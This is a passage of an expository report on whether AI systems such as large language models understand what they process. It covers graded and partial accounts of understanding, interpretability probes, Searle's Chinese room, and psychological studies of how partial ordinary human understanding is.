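# Graded, partial and alien forms of understanding in AI systems

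## The yes-or-no question and three alternatives to it

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on an enormous amount of text to read and write text itself. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the best-known program built on one. Since these systems began to hold conversations, write software and pass professional exams, computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over whether they understand any of what they process. The same question comes up for programs that have little to do with language, such as those that play chess or Go or predict the shapes of proteins.

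"Understanding" has no agreed definition. Most people in the debate would accept that someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts are connected, and shows it by handling new cases. They disagree about whether understanding also requires other things, such as a body or experience of the things that words stand for. This report uses "target" to mean the thing understood, such as English syntax or a city's street network.

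People usually treat understanding in AI systems as a yes-or-no question. The three alternatives are that understanding may vary with what is being understood, that it may come in degrees, and that it may come in different kinds.

### How a network learns, and what a language model predicts

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which their inventors modelled loosely on the brain. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a number called its weight. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result to the next layer. The first layer receives an image or a sentence as numbers, and the last layer produces an answer that depends on the weights.

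A network gets its weights through a process engineers call training. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Stratos Idreos describes how a network comes to recognise tumours in medical images. The weights start out as random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. Engineers feed in hundreds of images that they know contain tumours and hundreds that they know do not. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that error, example after example.

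The interesting test is an image that was not among the examples. A network that answered correctly only for images it had already processed would have memorised them, and a list of labelled images could do the same. Success on unseen cases is called generalisation, and it can be easy or hard. A new image from the same hospital and scanner closely resembles the training images, but one from an unfamiliar scanner may not. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the statisticians' terms for this contrast. A system interpolates when the new case lies in a region that its training examples cover well, and extrapolates when the case lies outside that region.

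A language model trains on text, and the text itself supplies the right answers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then has one task, to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

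P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the network, each token is a long list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into that list. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the sporting and animal meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. A model with only this training continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

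### Two camps and a poll

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the argument soon after it had become heated. They recall that until a few years earlier, AI researchers had generally agreed that their machines did not understand. Face-recognition software, for example, worked well but did not represent the fact that faces are parts of bodies. Language models ended this consensus. One camp pointed to their fluent conversation and their scores on standard tests of "language understanding", where the largest models often matched or beat people. The other camp held that models learn the form of language from text but not its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly even though it has never felt one. The philosopher Cheryl Chen was still making much the same objection in 2025, when she told Harvard that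 genuine understanding requires a place in the world that ChatGPT does not have.

Sceptics also had evidence from a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a short argument and two statements, and the task is to choose the statement that fits. An item might argue that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and then offer "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer whatever the argument was about. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Researchers call reliance on such cues a shortcut. The result covers only one early model on one test, but it leads Mitchell and Krakauer to worry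 that much larger models may exploit correlations too subtle for anyone to notice. Their worry is plausible but hard to refute, since a determined sceptic can attribute any success to a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

In a 2022 survey of language researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues), 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The question was about a possible model, not any that existed in 2022. Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also receive images or other sensory data. It was also higher among respondents in the United States (61 per cent) than among those in Europe (31 per cent). The pollsters deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the definition they preferred,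 so some of the disagreement may be over the word. Mitchell and Krakauer cite the survey's 51–49 split as the view of 480 people, but that is the number who completed the questionnaire. The results are based on the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5 per cent of all researchers who met that condition.

A later survey gives only shaky evidence that opinion has moved since the even split of 2022. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues questioned 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36 per cent marked understanding as something that current language models lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. But respondents were ticking items on a list, and someone who left a box unticked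 did not necessarily believe that the models have that ability. For example, 47 per cent did not tick embodiment, which ChatGPT plainly lacks. About 71 per cent of the same researchers denied that the models were intelligent.

The debate was still unresolved in 2026, and Millière and Buckner call it starkly polarised, but some of the arguments are no longer convincing. One is that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann note that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet animals also form social bonds. Wholesale memorisation is not an adequate explanation either, because models reproduce some training passages word for word but also produce text that occurs nowhere in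 their training data. A subtler sceptical position remains, which is that models do generalise, but reliably only by interpolation, near the examples they trained on. The evidence for it is brittleness, the collapse of performance after a trivial change to a problem.

Brittleness can be interpreted in more than one way, because a system's performance on a given test can differ from its competence, meaning what it is able to do under ideal conditions. A shortcut lets a system perform well without the competence. An auxiliary factor, such as a confusing instruction, can also make a competent system perform badly.

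### Other things, less, or differently

Millière and Buckner assess the capacities of language models one at a time and reach different conclusions for different capacities, which a single yes-or-no answer would obscure. They find a large body of evidence that models are sensitive to abstract syntactic structure. In experiments with artificial languages, standard models recombine familiar words in familiar sentence patterns almost perfectly but fail almost completely when the tests require new patterns, although flaws in the tests may explain part of the failure. Whether models reason depends on how demanding a definition of "reasoning" one uses.

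The same is true of people. A piano tuner may know exactly why a string goes sharp in damp weather but be unable to say what makes a sonata coherent, while a pianist may be able to explain the sonata but not the string. Asking which of them understands pianos doesn't specify which aspect of pianos is meant.

Understanding can come in degrees. A child on holiday knows that the sea comes in and goes out. A fisherman knows that high water arrives about fifty minutes later each day, and that the highest tides follow the new and the full moon. An oceanographer can derive both facts from the pull of the Moon and the Sun. All three know something about the same subject, and it would be arbitrary to say that understanding of the tides begins with the fisherman. They differ in breadth (how many coasts and seasons each can deal with), depth (how basic and unifying their principles are) and robustness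 (how well their knowledge holds up in unusual conditions, such as when a storm drives the water in).

Understanding can also differ in kind. Suppose two bookkeepers add long columns of figures. One adds digit by digit and carries, as schools teach, while the other learned on an abacus and moves imaginary beads. Neither method is a weaker version of the other. The bookkeepers may be equally fast and accurate, so a test that only marked their totals right or wrong could not distinguish them, but their errors could, because a misplaced bead produces a different wrong total from a forgotten carry. Concepts can differ as well as methods, and people call a machine's understanding alien when it differs from the human kind in either respect. Mitchell and Krakauer raised this possibility in 2022, when they asked whether statistical correlation on an unimaginable scale might amount to "a new, nonhuman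 form of understanding". They also asked whether talk of understanding in AI systems is a category error and whether models form humanlike concepts.

The tuner and the pianist may be equally accomplished, so understanding can differ in target without differing in degree. The fisherman's apprentice understands less than the fisherman, but about the same sea and in the same way. The bookkeepers differ only in method. Any of these differences can occur without the other two, and failing a test does not by itself show which of them is responsible. Keller and Eisenmann recount a dispute that illustrates this. Psychologists use stories to test whether children can track another person's false belief. In one, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that in fact holds popcorn, and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed the standard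 version. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still predicted a false belief. Ullman concluded that language models probably have no grasp of other minds.

That conclusion treats the ability as all or nothing, but other researchers have read the evidence in each of the three ways. Michal Kosinski found that the stronger GPT-4 solved about as many newly written stories as six-year-old children do, which places its ability on a scale. Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to a different problem, the models' failure to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors went away when the story stated this. Van der Meulen and colleagues proposed that we should expect a different form of the ability in a system that takes in the world so differently from people.

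Some people will not accept the move away from a yes-or-no question. Anyone who thinks that understanding requires a body, or felt experience, can agree that it comes in degrees and still place every language model at zero. Those who reject the yes-or-no question also disagree about what should replace it. One respondent to the survey by Højer and colleagues rejected its questions, arguing that every dimension of intelligence is a matter of degree and that no threshold separates the intelligent from the rest. Højer and colleagues had avoided a graded scale partly because, following the primatologist Frans de Waal, they held that different kinds of cognition need not form a hierarchy, so a single scale may not fit them.

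### Looking inside

Test scores can't reveal how a network reaches its answers, just as the bookkeepers' totals could not reveal their methods. We can ask a person how they reached an answer. With a network, researchers can in principle do something better, which is to inspect the machinery. They can read every number inside it, whereas one data point from a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the numbers are unlabelled, and single neurons are poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority.

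Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons at once. The activity at one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space. The further the activity lies along it, the more strongly the network is responding to a particular property of the input, such as a reference to Texas, and the more that property affects the output. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The method takes much manual labour and works for only some inputs, so a success like this shows only how a model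 handled certain questions.

A probe is a narrower test of whether a network contains a given piece of information. Millière and Buckner use the example "The keys to the cabinet", which takes the verb "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To test whether a model encodes the number of the subject, researchers record its internal activity on many sentences with subjects known to be singular or plural, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart from that activity alone. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the network.

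Probes can mislead in two ways. First, the classifier may learn a shortcut. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that supposedly detected whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the original statements, perhaps because they had learned to detect something like "simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia". Second, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model uses it, researchers need to intervene by changing the internal activity and observing the output. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activity, its verbs stopped agreeing properly with their subjects.

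Researchers can use the same tools to examine a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" from the activity at that moment, then shift the activity towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model then writes a singular verb, they have evidence, though not proof, that it had the subject's number wrong and that this caused the error.

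## What it means to say that understanding comes in degrees

### A table and a formula

To say that one system understands a subject better than another, we need some view of what it has more of. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, show how much depends on that view with two imaginary programs. Both take a number of seconds and predict how far a dropped object will have fallen. LOOK-UP contains a table of measured falls and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws:

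d = ½gt²

Here t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. After three seconds the formula gives about 44 metres. It ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent.

Two scientists who agree on all these facts may still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he thinks that understanding consists, at least partly, in doing well on the test. Dr Decode thinks that a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because of what is inside it. Chen and colleagues do not take sides, but they complain that people who argue about test scores rarely say whether they take the score to be the understanding itself or evidence of it.

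The scores also depend on how the questions are chosen. Suppose LOOK-UP is always right about times in its table and never right about any others, while EQUATION is right 76 per cent of the time whatever the question. LOOK-UP then scores higher only if more than 76 per cent of the questions are about times in its table. If an examiner picked times at random, such as 2.37 or 5.81 seconds, LOOK-UP would get almost every question wrong.

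### Structure, ability, history and experience

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based view, on which a system understands a target if it has the right representations or algorithms inside it. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time (if the time doubles, the distance quadruples). LOOK-UP's entries roughly follow that pattern, but the table doesn't explicitly represent it. On one version of this account, understanding is deeper when it includes more basic principles. Physicists can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws, so a model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's. However, a system might contain the right structure without that structure guiding what it does. If a man constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that he understood it, even if a scan showed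 that his brain encoded it.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This need not favour LOOK-UP, because a system's abilities extend beyond the questions on any one test. EQUATION can still give an answer for a time that is missing from the table, which LOOK-UP cannot. Understanding deepens as a system succeeds in a wider range of cases, including unfamiliar conditions and questions about what would have happened if things had been different. But it is hard to tell which ability a set of successes reveals. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down, but any claim about an ability also covers cases that nobody has tried, which is one reason to look inside the system as well.

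Either account can include a further requirement about the system's history. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number is connected to strawberries only because the training images in that class were pictures of strawberries. On this view, understanding deepens as connections to the target become more numerous, more direct or more accurate, so a system that has received both pictures and words plausibly understands strawberries better than one that has received only words. The requirement can even count in favour of LOOK-UP, which has a direct link to real falls if its entries come from real measurements, although it would be generous to say that it understands gravity.

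Understanding could also require experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, even if she knows the word. Deeper understanding would then mean broader or more intense experience, as when someone who has read about strawberries finally tastes one. This criterion does not help to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since presumably neither feels anything. Chen and colleagues include all these options in a five-step procedure for checking claims about machines and do not recommend one over the others.

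### What epistemologists have tried to measure

Philosophers who study knowledge have also proposed theories of what better understanding is, mostly with people in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* singles out Jonathan Kvanvig's 2003 discussion as influential. Kvanvig distinguished understanding that something is so from understanding a whole body of information, which requires grasping how its items explain and support one another. For example, a student might know every date in the French Revolution without understanding the Revolution.

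"Grasp" is a metaphor, and other philosophers have tried to replace it with something that can be checked. Alison Hills proposed in 2016 that a person who grasps why something is so can explain it, infer it when they learn the reason for it, and do the same in similar cases. James Woodward, as Chen and colleagues report, traces talk of grasping to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. One such question is how far the object would have fallen on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. With that number, the formula gives 7.2 metres in three seconds instead of 44. LOOK-UP's table has nothing that would help answer the question. On these proposals, more understanding would be success in more cases or with more what-if questions.

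Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, starts with the highest degree of understanding and works down. He thinks that many earlier philosophers went wrong by starting with the minimum that counts as understanding and setting it too high. He takes one of his examples, a thought experiment of Galileo's, from Peter Lipton. Suppose that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and that a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that the acceleration of a falling body cannot depend on its mass. Someone who follows this argument has understood something about falling, even though they have no theory of it and cannot explain what determines the acceleration.

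Kelp therefore starts with an ideal, which is to know everything about a phenomenon and to have beliefs that depend on one another as the facts do. The closer someone comes to this ideal, the better they understand the phenomenon. To show why the connections between beliefs matter, Kelp imagines someone who knows several facts about a piece of litmus paper that has turned red, including that the substance on it was an acid and that acids turn blue litmus red. This person learned each fact from a different source in a different language and has not yet put them together, and so has the knowledge but little or no understanding.

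Kelp thinks that when people say without qualification that someone understands a subject, they mean that the person knows enough about it for the task at hand. A pupil may count as understanding the geography of Scotland when primary school teachers discuss an exam, but not when a university is hiring a professor of geography. The standard has also changed over the centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle reserved *episteme*, the Greek term closest to "understanding", for exceptionally high achievement, whereas people today often credit one another with a fairly low grade of understanding.

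Kelp offers no way to measure distance from his ideal, so it is unclear whether a missing fact is worse than a missing connection. He remarks that it is tempting to equate completeness with breadth and connectedness with depth, but he doesn't develop the idea. His account is also hard to apply to machines, because it requires knowledge, or at least justified belief, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs.

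Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, comes closer to a measure. He argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. His logic students, just after cramming for an exam, could perhaps recite more facts about logic than he could, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can reconstruct the proof from a few basic facts and rules, and in his view this ability is what understanding is. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

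Wilkenfeld takes his measure, minimum description length, from statistical learning. It adds the length of a rule to the length of the data when described using that rule. For falling objects, Newton's formula plus a list of small corrections for air resistance takes up less space than the table, if the table is long enough. By this standard EQUATION has captured something that LOOK-UP has missed. But Wilkenfeld means his account to apply to people. A computer might compress a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but he doesn't think a person who did the same would understand the proof any better. So a machine could compress a subject very well using regularities that no person would use, and we could not tell from his theory whether it understood the subject less than we do or in a different way.

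### One ranking or a partial order

EQUATION beats LOOK-UP on basic principles, what-if questions and compression, so the two are easy to rank. Two better programs would be harder to rank. PLANETS calculates the pull of gravity from the mass and radius of any planet or moon, then computes the fall, but it ignores air. DESCENT uses curves that engineers have fitted to thousands of falls through the Earth's atmosphere, including those of hailstones, feathers and parachutists, and it stays accurate in wind and rain. PLANETS has more depth, because it derives the value of g that EQUATION takes as given. DESCENT is more robust, since a little air is enough to make PLANETS badly wrong about a feather. Ranking them requires deciding how much robustness a given amount of depth is worth, and a parachute maker would probably decide differently from an engineer planning a Moon landing.

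Other pairs do have a clear order. For example, PLANETS can do everything EQUATION can, and more. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and some pairs have no ranking. Even breadth alone may not produce a single ranking. PLANETS covers airless moons, DESCENT covers feathers, and neither range includes the other. Counting the cases each program can handle doesn't rank them unless we know how much weight to give each case.

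The same difficulty arises with other dimensions. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, how well people understand a subject through a theory depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how justified they are in accepting it. An engineer might use a theory expertly but have taken it on trust, while a historian of science might know the evidence for the same theory but be unable to solve problems with it.

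Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, has worked out a formal logic for comparisons of this kind. Its two main expressions are:

Uᵢⁿφ: person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true

(i ≻ j)φ: person i understands why φ is true better than person j does

The standards get stricter as n rises, and anyone who meets one also meets all the easier ones. A person's degree of understanding is the highest level they reach. The comparison (i ≻ j)φ holds when i's degree is higher than j's and j knows that φ is true. Wei's example is why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who can say that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit meets a low standard, a physics student a higher one and a researcher one higher still. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun but does not know why ranks below the child. Wei proves that nobody understands something better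 than themselves, that two people cannot each understand it better than the other, and that if the researcher outranks the student and the student outranks the child, the researcher outranks the child.

For any one proposition, then, two people who both know it are either tied or ranked, because the logic defines levels as whole numbers. Wei does not settle what makes one standard stricter than another, but suggests specificity, systematic integration and robustness to changed circumstances as possibilities. If these conflict, as depth and robustness do for PLANETS and DESCENT, someone has to decide how to weigh them before the logic can apply. The logic also compares people on only one proposition at a time. A sailor might understand better than the researcher why the wind drops at dusk, but the logic cannot combine the two results into an overall ranking.

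### A formal test

For a question-and-answer test, examiners can settle the weights in advance. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define a scope as a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

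average score ≥ PG

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is a very small limit. Wrong answers are acceptable as long as there aren't too many. "I don't know" may also be acceptable, depending on the question. It might be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1, but it is an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the examiner draws a random sample and accepts a small risk of error, say 5 per cent. The passing grade is fairly cheap to check. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the examiner can be confident that its true average is above 0.81. The limit on ridiculous answers takes far more work. One way to set it is to require a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate as a limit of 0.00052.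 Now suppose that a system answers n random questions and none of the answers is ridiculous. If its true rate were 0.00052, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − 0.00052)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the examiner needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00052) ≈ 5,760 questions.

(The limit is closer to 0.000513, which raises the number of questions to about 5,840.) If a person has to judge the answers at $10 each, the test costs about $58,000, and the examiner has to repeat it whenever the developers retrain the model. A few ridiculous answers sharply increase the number of questions needed. With three, even 10,000 questions are not enough for a pass.

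Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a system shows the procedure it uses to multiply, the examiner can give it credit for all the multiplication questions and use the sample to test other things. But this works only if the system used that procedure and will use it every time, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge. They also argue that looking inside a system tells us nothing useful beyond how well it answers questions. These positions are in tension, because whether the system followed its stated procedure is a question about what happened inside it.

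Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models pass in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, and fail in larger ones. They based this on the models' known lapses, not on a full run of their test, and much stronger models have appeared since. A deeper objection is that a look-up table could pass the test. LOOK-UP would pass easily if the scope contained only the times in its table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would reply that a natural subject is never that small, but a big enough table could pass on a big scope too. They also accept "I looked it up in a precise table" as a legitimate explanation of an answer. The philosopher Ned Block described a system that used look-up tables to mimic intelligence, and argued that it might understand nothing.

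### Could the degree be zero?

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, readily agreed with critics that understanding has degrees, kinds and levels. He said he understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he held that his car and his adding machine understood nothing, and that no computer understood anything simply by running a program. He described the computer's understanding as zero rather than partial or incomplete.

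Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules telling him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. The rules are so good that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything the program does, yet he does not understand a word of the stories. Searle concluded that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

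The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. The two share a body, but under certain further conditions Dr Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Mr Hyde does not. The two sides still disagree about whether a process can understand something that the person carrying it out does not.

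Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, go further and rule out understanding for all machines, present and future. They argue that people write sentences with intentions, and that the text keeps only a trace of those intentions in the arrangement of its words. A language model captures the arrangement, but only a human reader recovers the meaning, by interpreting the output. They also argue that future machines cannot have will or consciousness because neither can be modelled mathematically. That is a very strong claim, and they refer readers to their book for the argument. They compare loose definitions of machine understanding to defining "flying" as "moving in the air" and then jumping up and down.

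The comparison with jumping is a serious challenge to graded accounts, because jumping higher is not flying a little. If machine understanding is like this, a ranking by breadth, depth and robustness only shows which system jumps highest. None of the theories of degree rules that out. Kelp's scale measures knowledge or justified belief, Wei compares only parties who both know the fact in question, and Wilkenfeld's account is about people. An ability-based account does credit a successful program with some understanding, but only because it counts successful performance as understanding, which Searle denied.

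Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that even a machine that merely follows rules about symbols has some understanding, because it has to identify each symbol and its position among the others. Havlík calls this "minimal semantic contents" and thinks Searle was wrong to assume a complete gap between form and meaning. But the man in Searle's Chinese room can tell the symbols apart by their shapes, and he has no idea that one of them stands for a hamburger. By the same reasoning, an adding machine would have minimal contents too. Some people would accept that, but they would still need to show that telling symbols apart is a small amount of the understanding a reader has.

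Searle's scale raises a problem for him as well. The obvious evidence that he understands French better than German is that he can follow more French stories and answer more questions about them, which is how an ability-based account measures understanding. He could reply that good answers are evidence of understanding in his case because he knows what the words refer to, and that the same evidence is misleading in the Chinese room. That position is consistent, but he then has to explain what it is to know a word's meaning. Searle's answer was that it depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that a machine with equivalent powers could think too. He did not identify those powers precisely enough for anyone to check whether a particular machine has them.

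## Bicycles and zips: how partial ordinary human understanding is

Searle measured the computer against himself, a man who plainly understands stories in English. But psychologists have found that people understand zips, bicycles and even some sentences less well than they think, and philosophers have long credited people with concepts they only half grasp. If partial understanding is normal in people, it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine understand completely. It is harder to say whether a machine's gaps in understanding are like ours.

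### Explaining a zip

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, volunteers learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating themselves again along the way.

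The first experiment had only 16participants, all Yale students, whose ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain the items. Someone who uses a zip every day might write that the slider pulls the two sides together, then realise they don't know how. The slider has a narrowing channel that presses the two rows of teeth into each other on the way up, and a wedge that forces them apart on the way down. Ratings fell further for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports the same drop for political policies, in a much larger sample than earlier studies used.

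Some of the drop may come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people who rate their understanding of a zip think of what it does, and discover only later that they have to describe its mechanism. Everyday English encourages this. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of a list of objects and then explain two of them, a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some were told from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. Their ratings for the zip fell much less than the other students' did, and the drop for the pump disappeared.

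However, the students' explanations stayed shallow even after they compared each object with similar ones, which Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had hoped would help them explain more. Their criticism therefore applies to how far people misjudge their own knowledge. It leaves open how much people know, which someone would have to find out by marking their answers.

### Drawing a bicycle

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested how well people understand bicycles. She gave 81 people at the University of Liverpool, mostly students, prospective students and their parents, an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then chose the correct position of each part from four pictures, so that nobody would fail just for drawing badly. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. In the drawings, 44 per cent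 of people made at least one such mistake, and 40 per cent chose at least one wrong picture. Most of those who got the chain wrong ran it around both wheels, which would require it to stretch whenever the rider steered.

Of the participants in Lawson's experiments who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned how to ride. Lawson told a second group of 94 to consider what the pedals and the chain do before they drew anything, and 60 per cent still made a mistake, so a failure to think about function does not fully explain the errors. The rate was higher than in the first group largely because the second included more women, who made more errors than men for reasons Lawson could not settle. Keen cyclists made errors in only 9 per cent of drawings, and ordinary people who had a real bicycle in front of them made errors in 16 per cent. People may store so little about bicycles because they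 can usually look at one.

A rider can be skilled enough to cope with rain, hills and a borrowed bicycle, but may understand little of how a bicycle works, and only superficially. One participant said afterwards, "I think I know less than I thought."

People also fail to use things they do know. Lawson, a regular scuba diver, once offered to fetch lead weight belts for herself and two friends from a boat in a harbour. She knew her own belt was adjusted to leave her only just buoyant. She put it on, took one of the others in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She nearly drowned before she let go of the extra belts. She had already known enough to predict that she would sink, but she put it together only afterwards.

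### Sentences that are understood well enough

Understanding can be partial even in language, which adults use all day. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the error, but few would miss it if the question named Napoleon.

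The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira found a comparable weakness in 2003 with much simpler material. People heard a sentence and had to name either the one who did the action or the one it was done to. They were right 93.5 per cent of the time for active sentences and 81.5 per cent for passive ones. After "The dog was bitten by the man", some said that the dog did the biting. *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro, 2002) had already proposed that listeners often settle for a rough interpretation that is good enough for the purpose, instead of working out the full meaning from the grammar. Since dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, a listener who relies on the words and general knowledge will usually be right.

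Researchers disagree about whether people misunderstand the sentence or only answer badly. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, argued that comprehension is good and that only the later judgement about the sentence is "good enough". Others have argued that passives are easy to interpret and that the errors arise afterwards, from the demands of the task. An experiment with drawings suggests that the error can occur during comprehension. People tend to reuse a sentence pattern they have just heard, and participants described drawings with passives more often after hearing plausible passives. They also did so after hearing implausible actives. One explanation is that listeners reinterpreted a sentence like "The man bit the dog" as the more likely event but kept the man first, giving "The man was bitten by the dog".

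Whichever side is right, nobody has concluded that English speakers do not understand the passive. We assume they have the competence and that something interfered with their performance.

### Elms, arthritis and experts

Philosophers have gone further and argued that a person can have a concept while lacking much of the knowledge that goes with it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and knew only that both were large deciduous trees. Yet he meant elms when he said "elm", and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm, even though nothing in his head accounted for the difference in meaning. Putnam attributed this to a division of labour among speakers, in which some people can identify elms and the rest of us use the word to mean the trees those people would identify.

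Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows many things about it, including that it has affected his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge thought the patient had a false belief about arthritis. If he had been using a private concept that also covered ailments of the thigh, his belief might have been true, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

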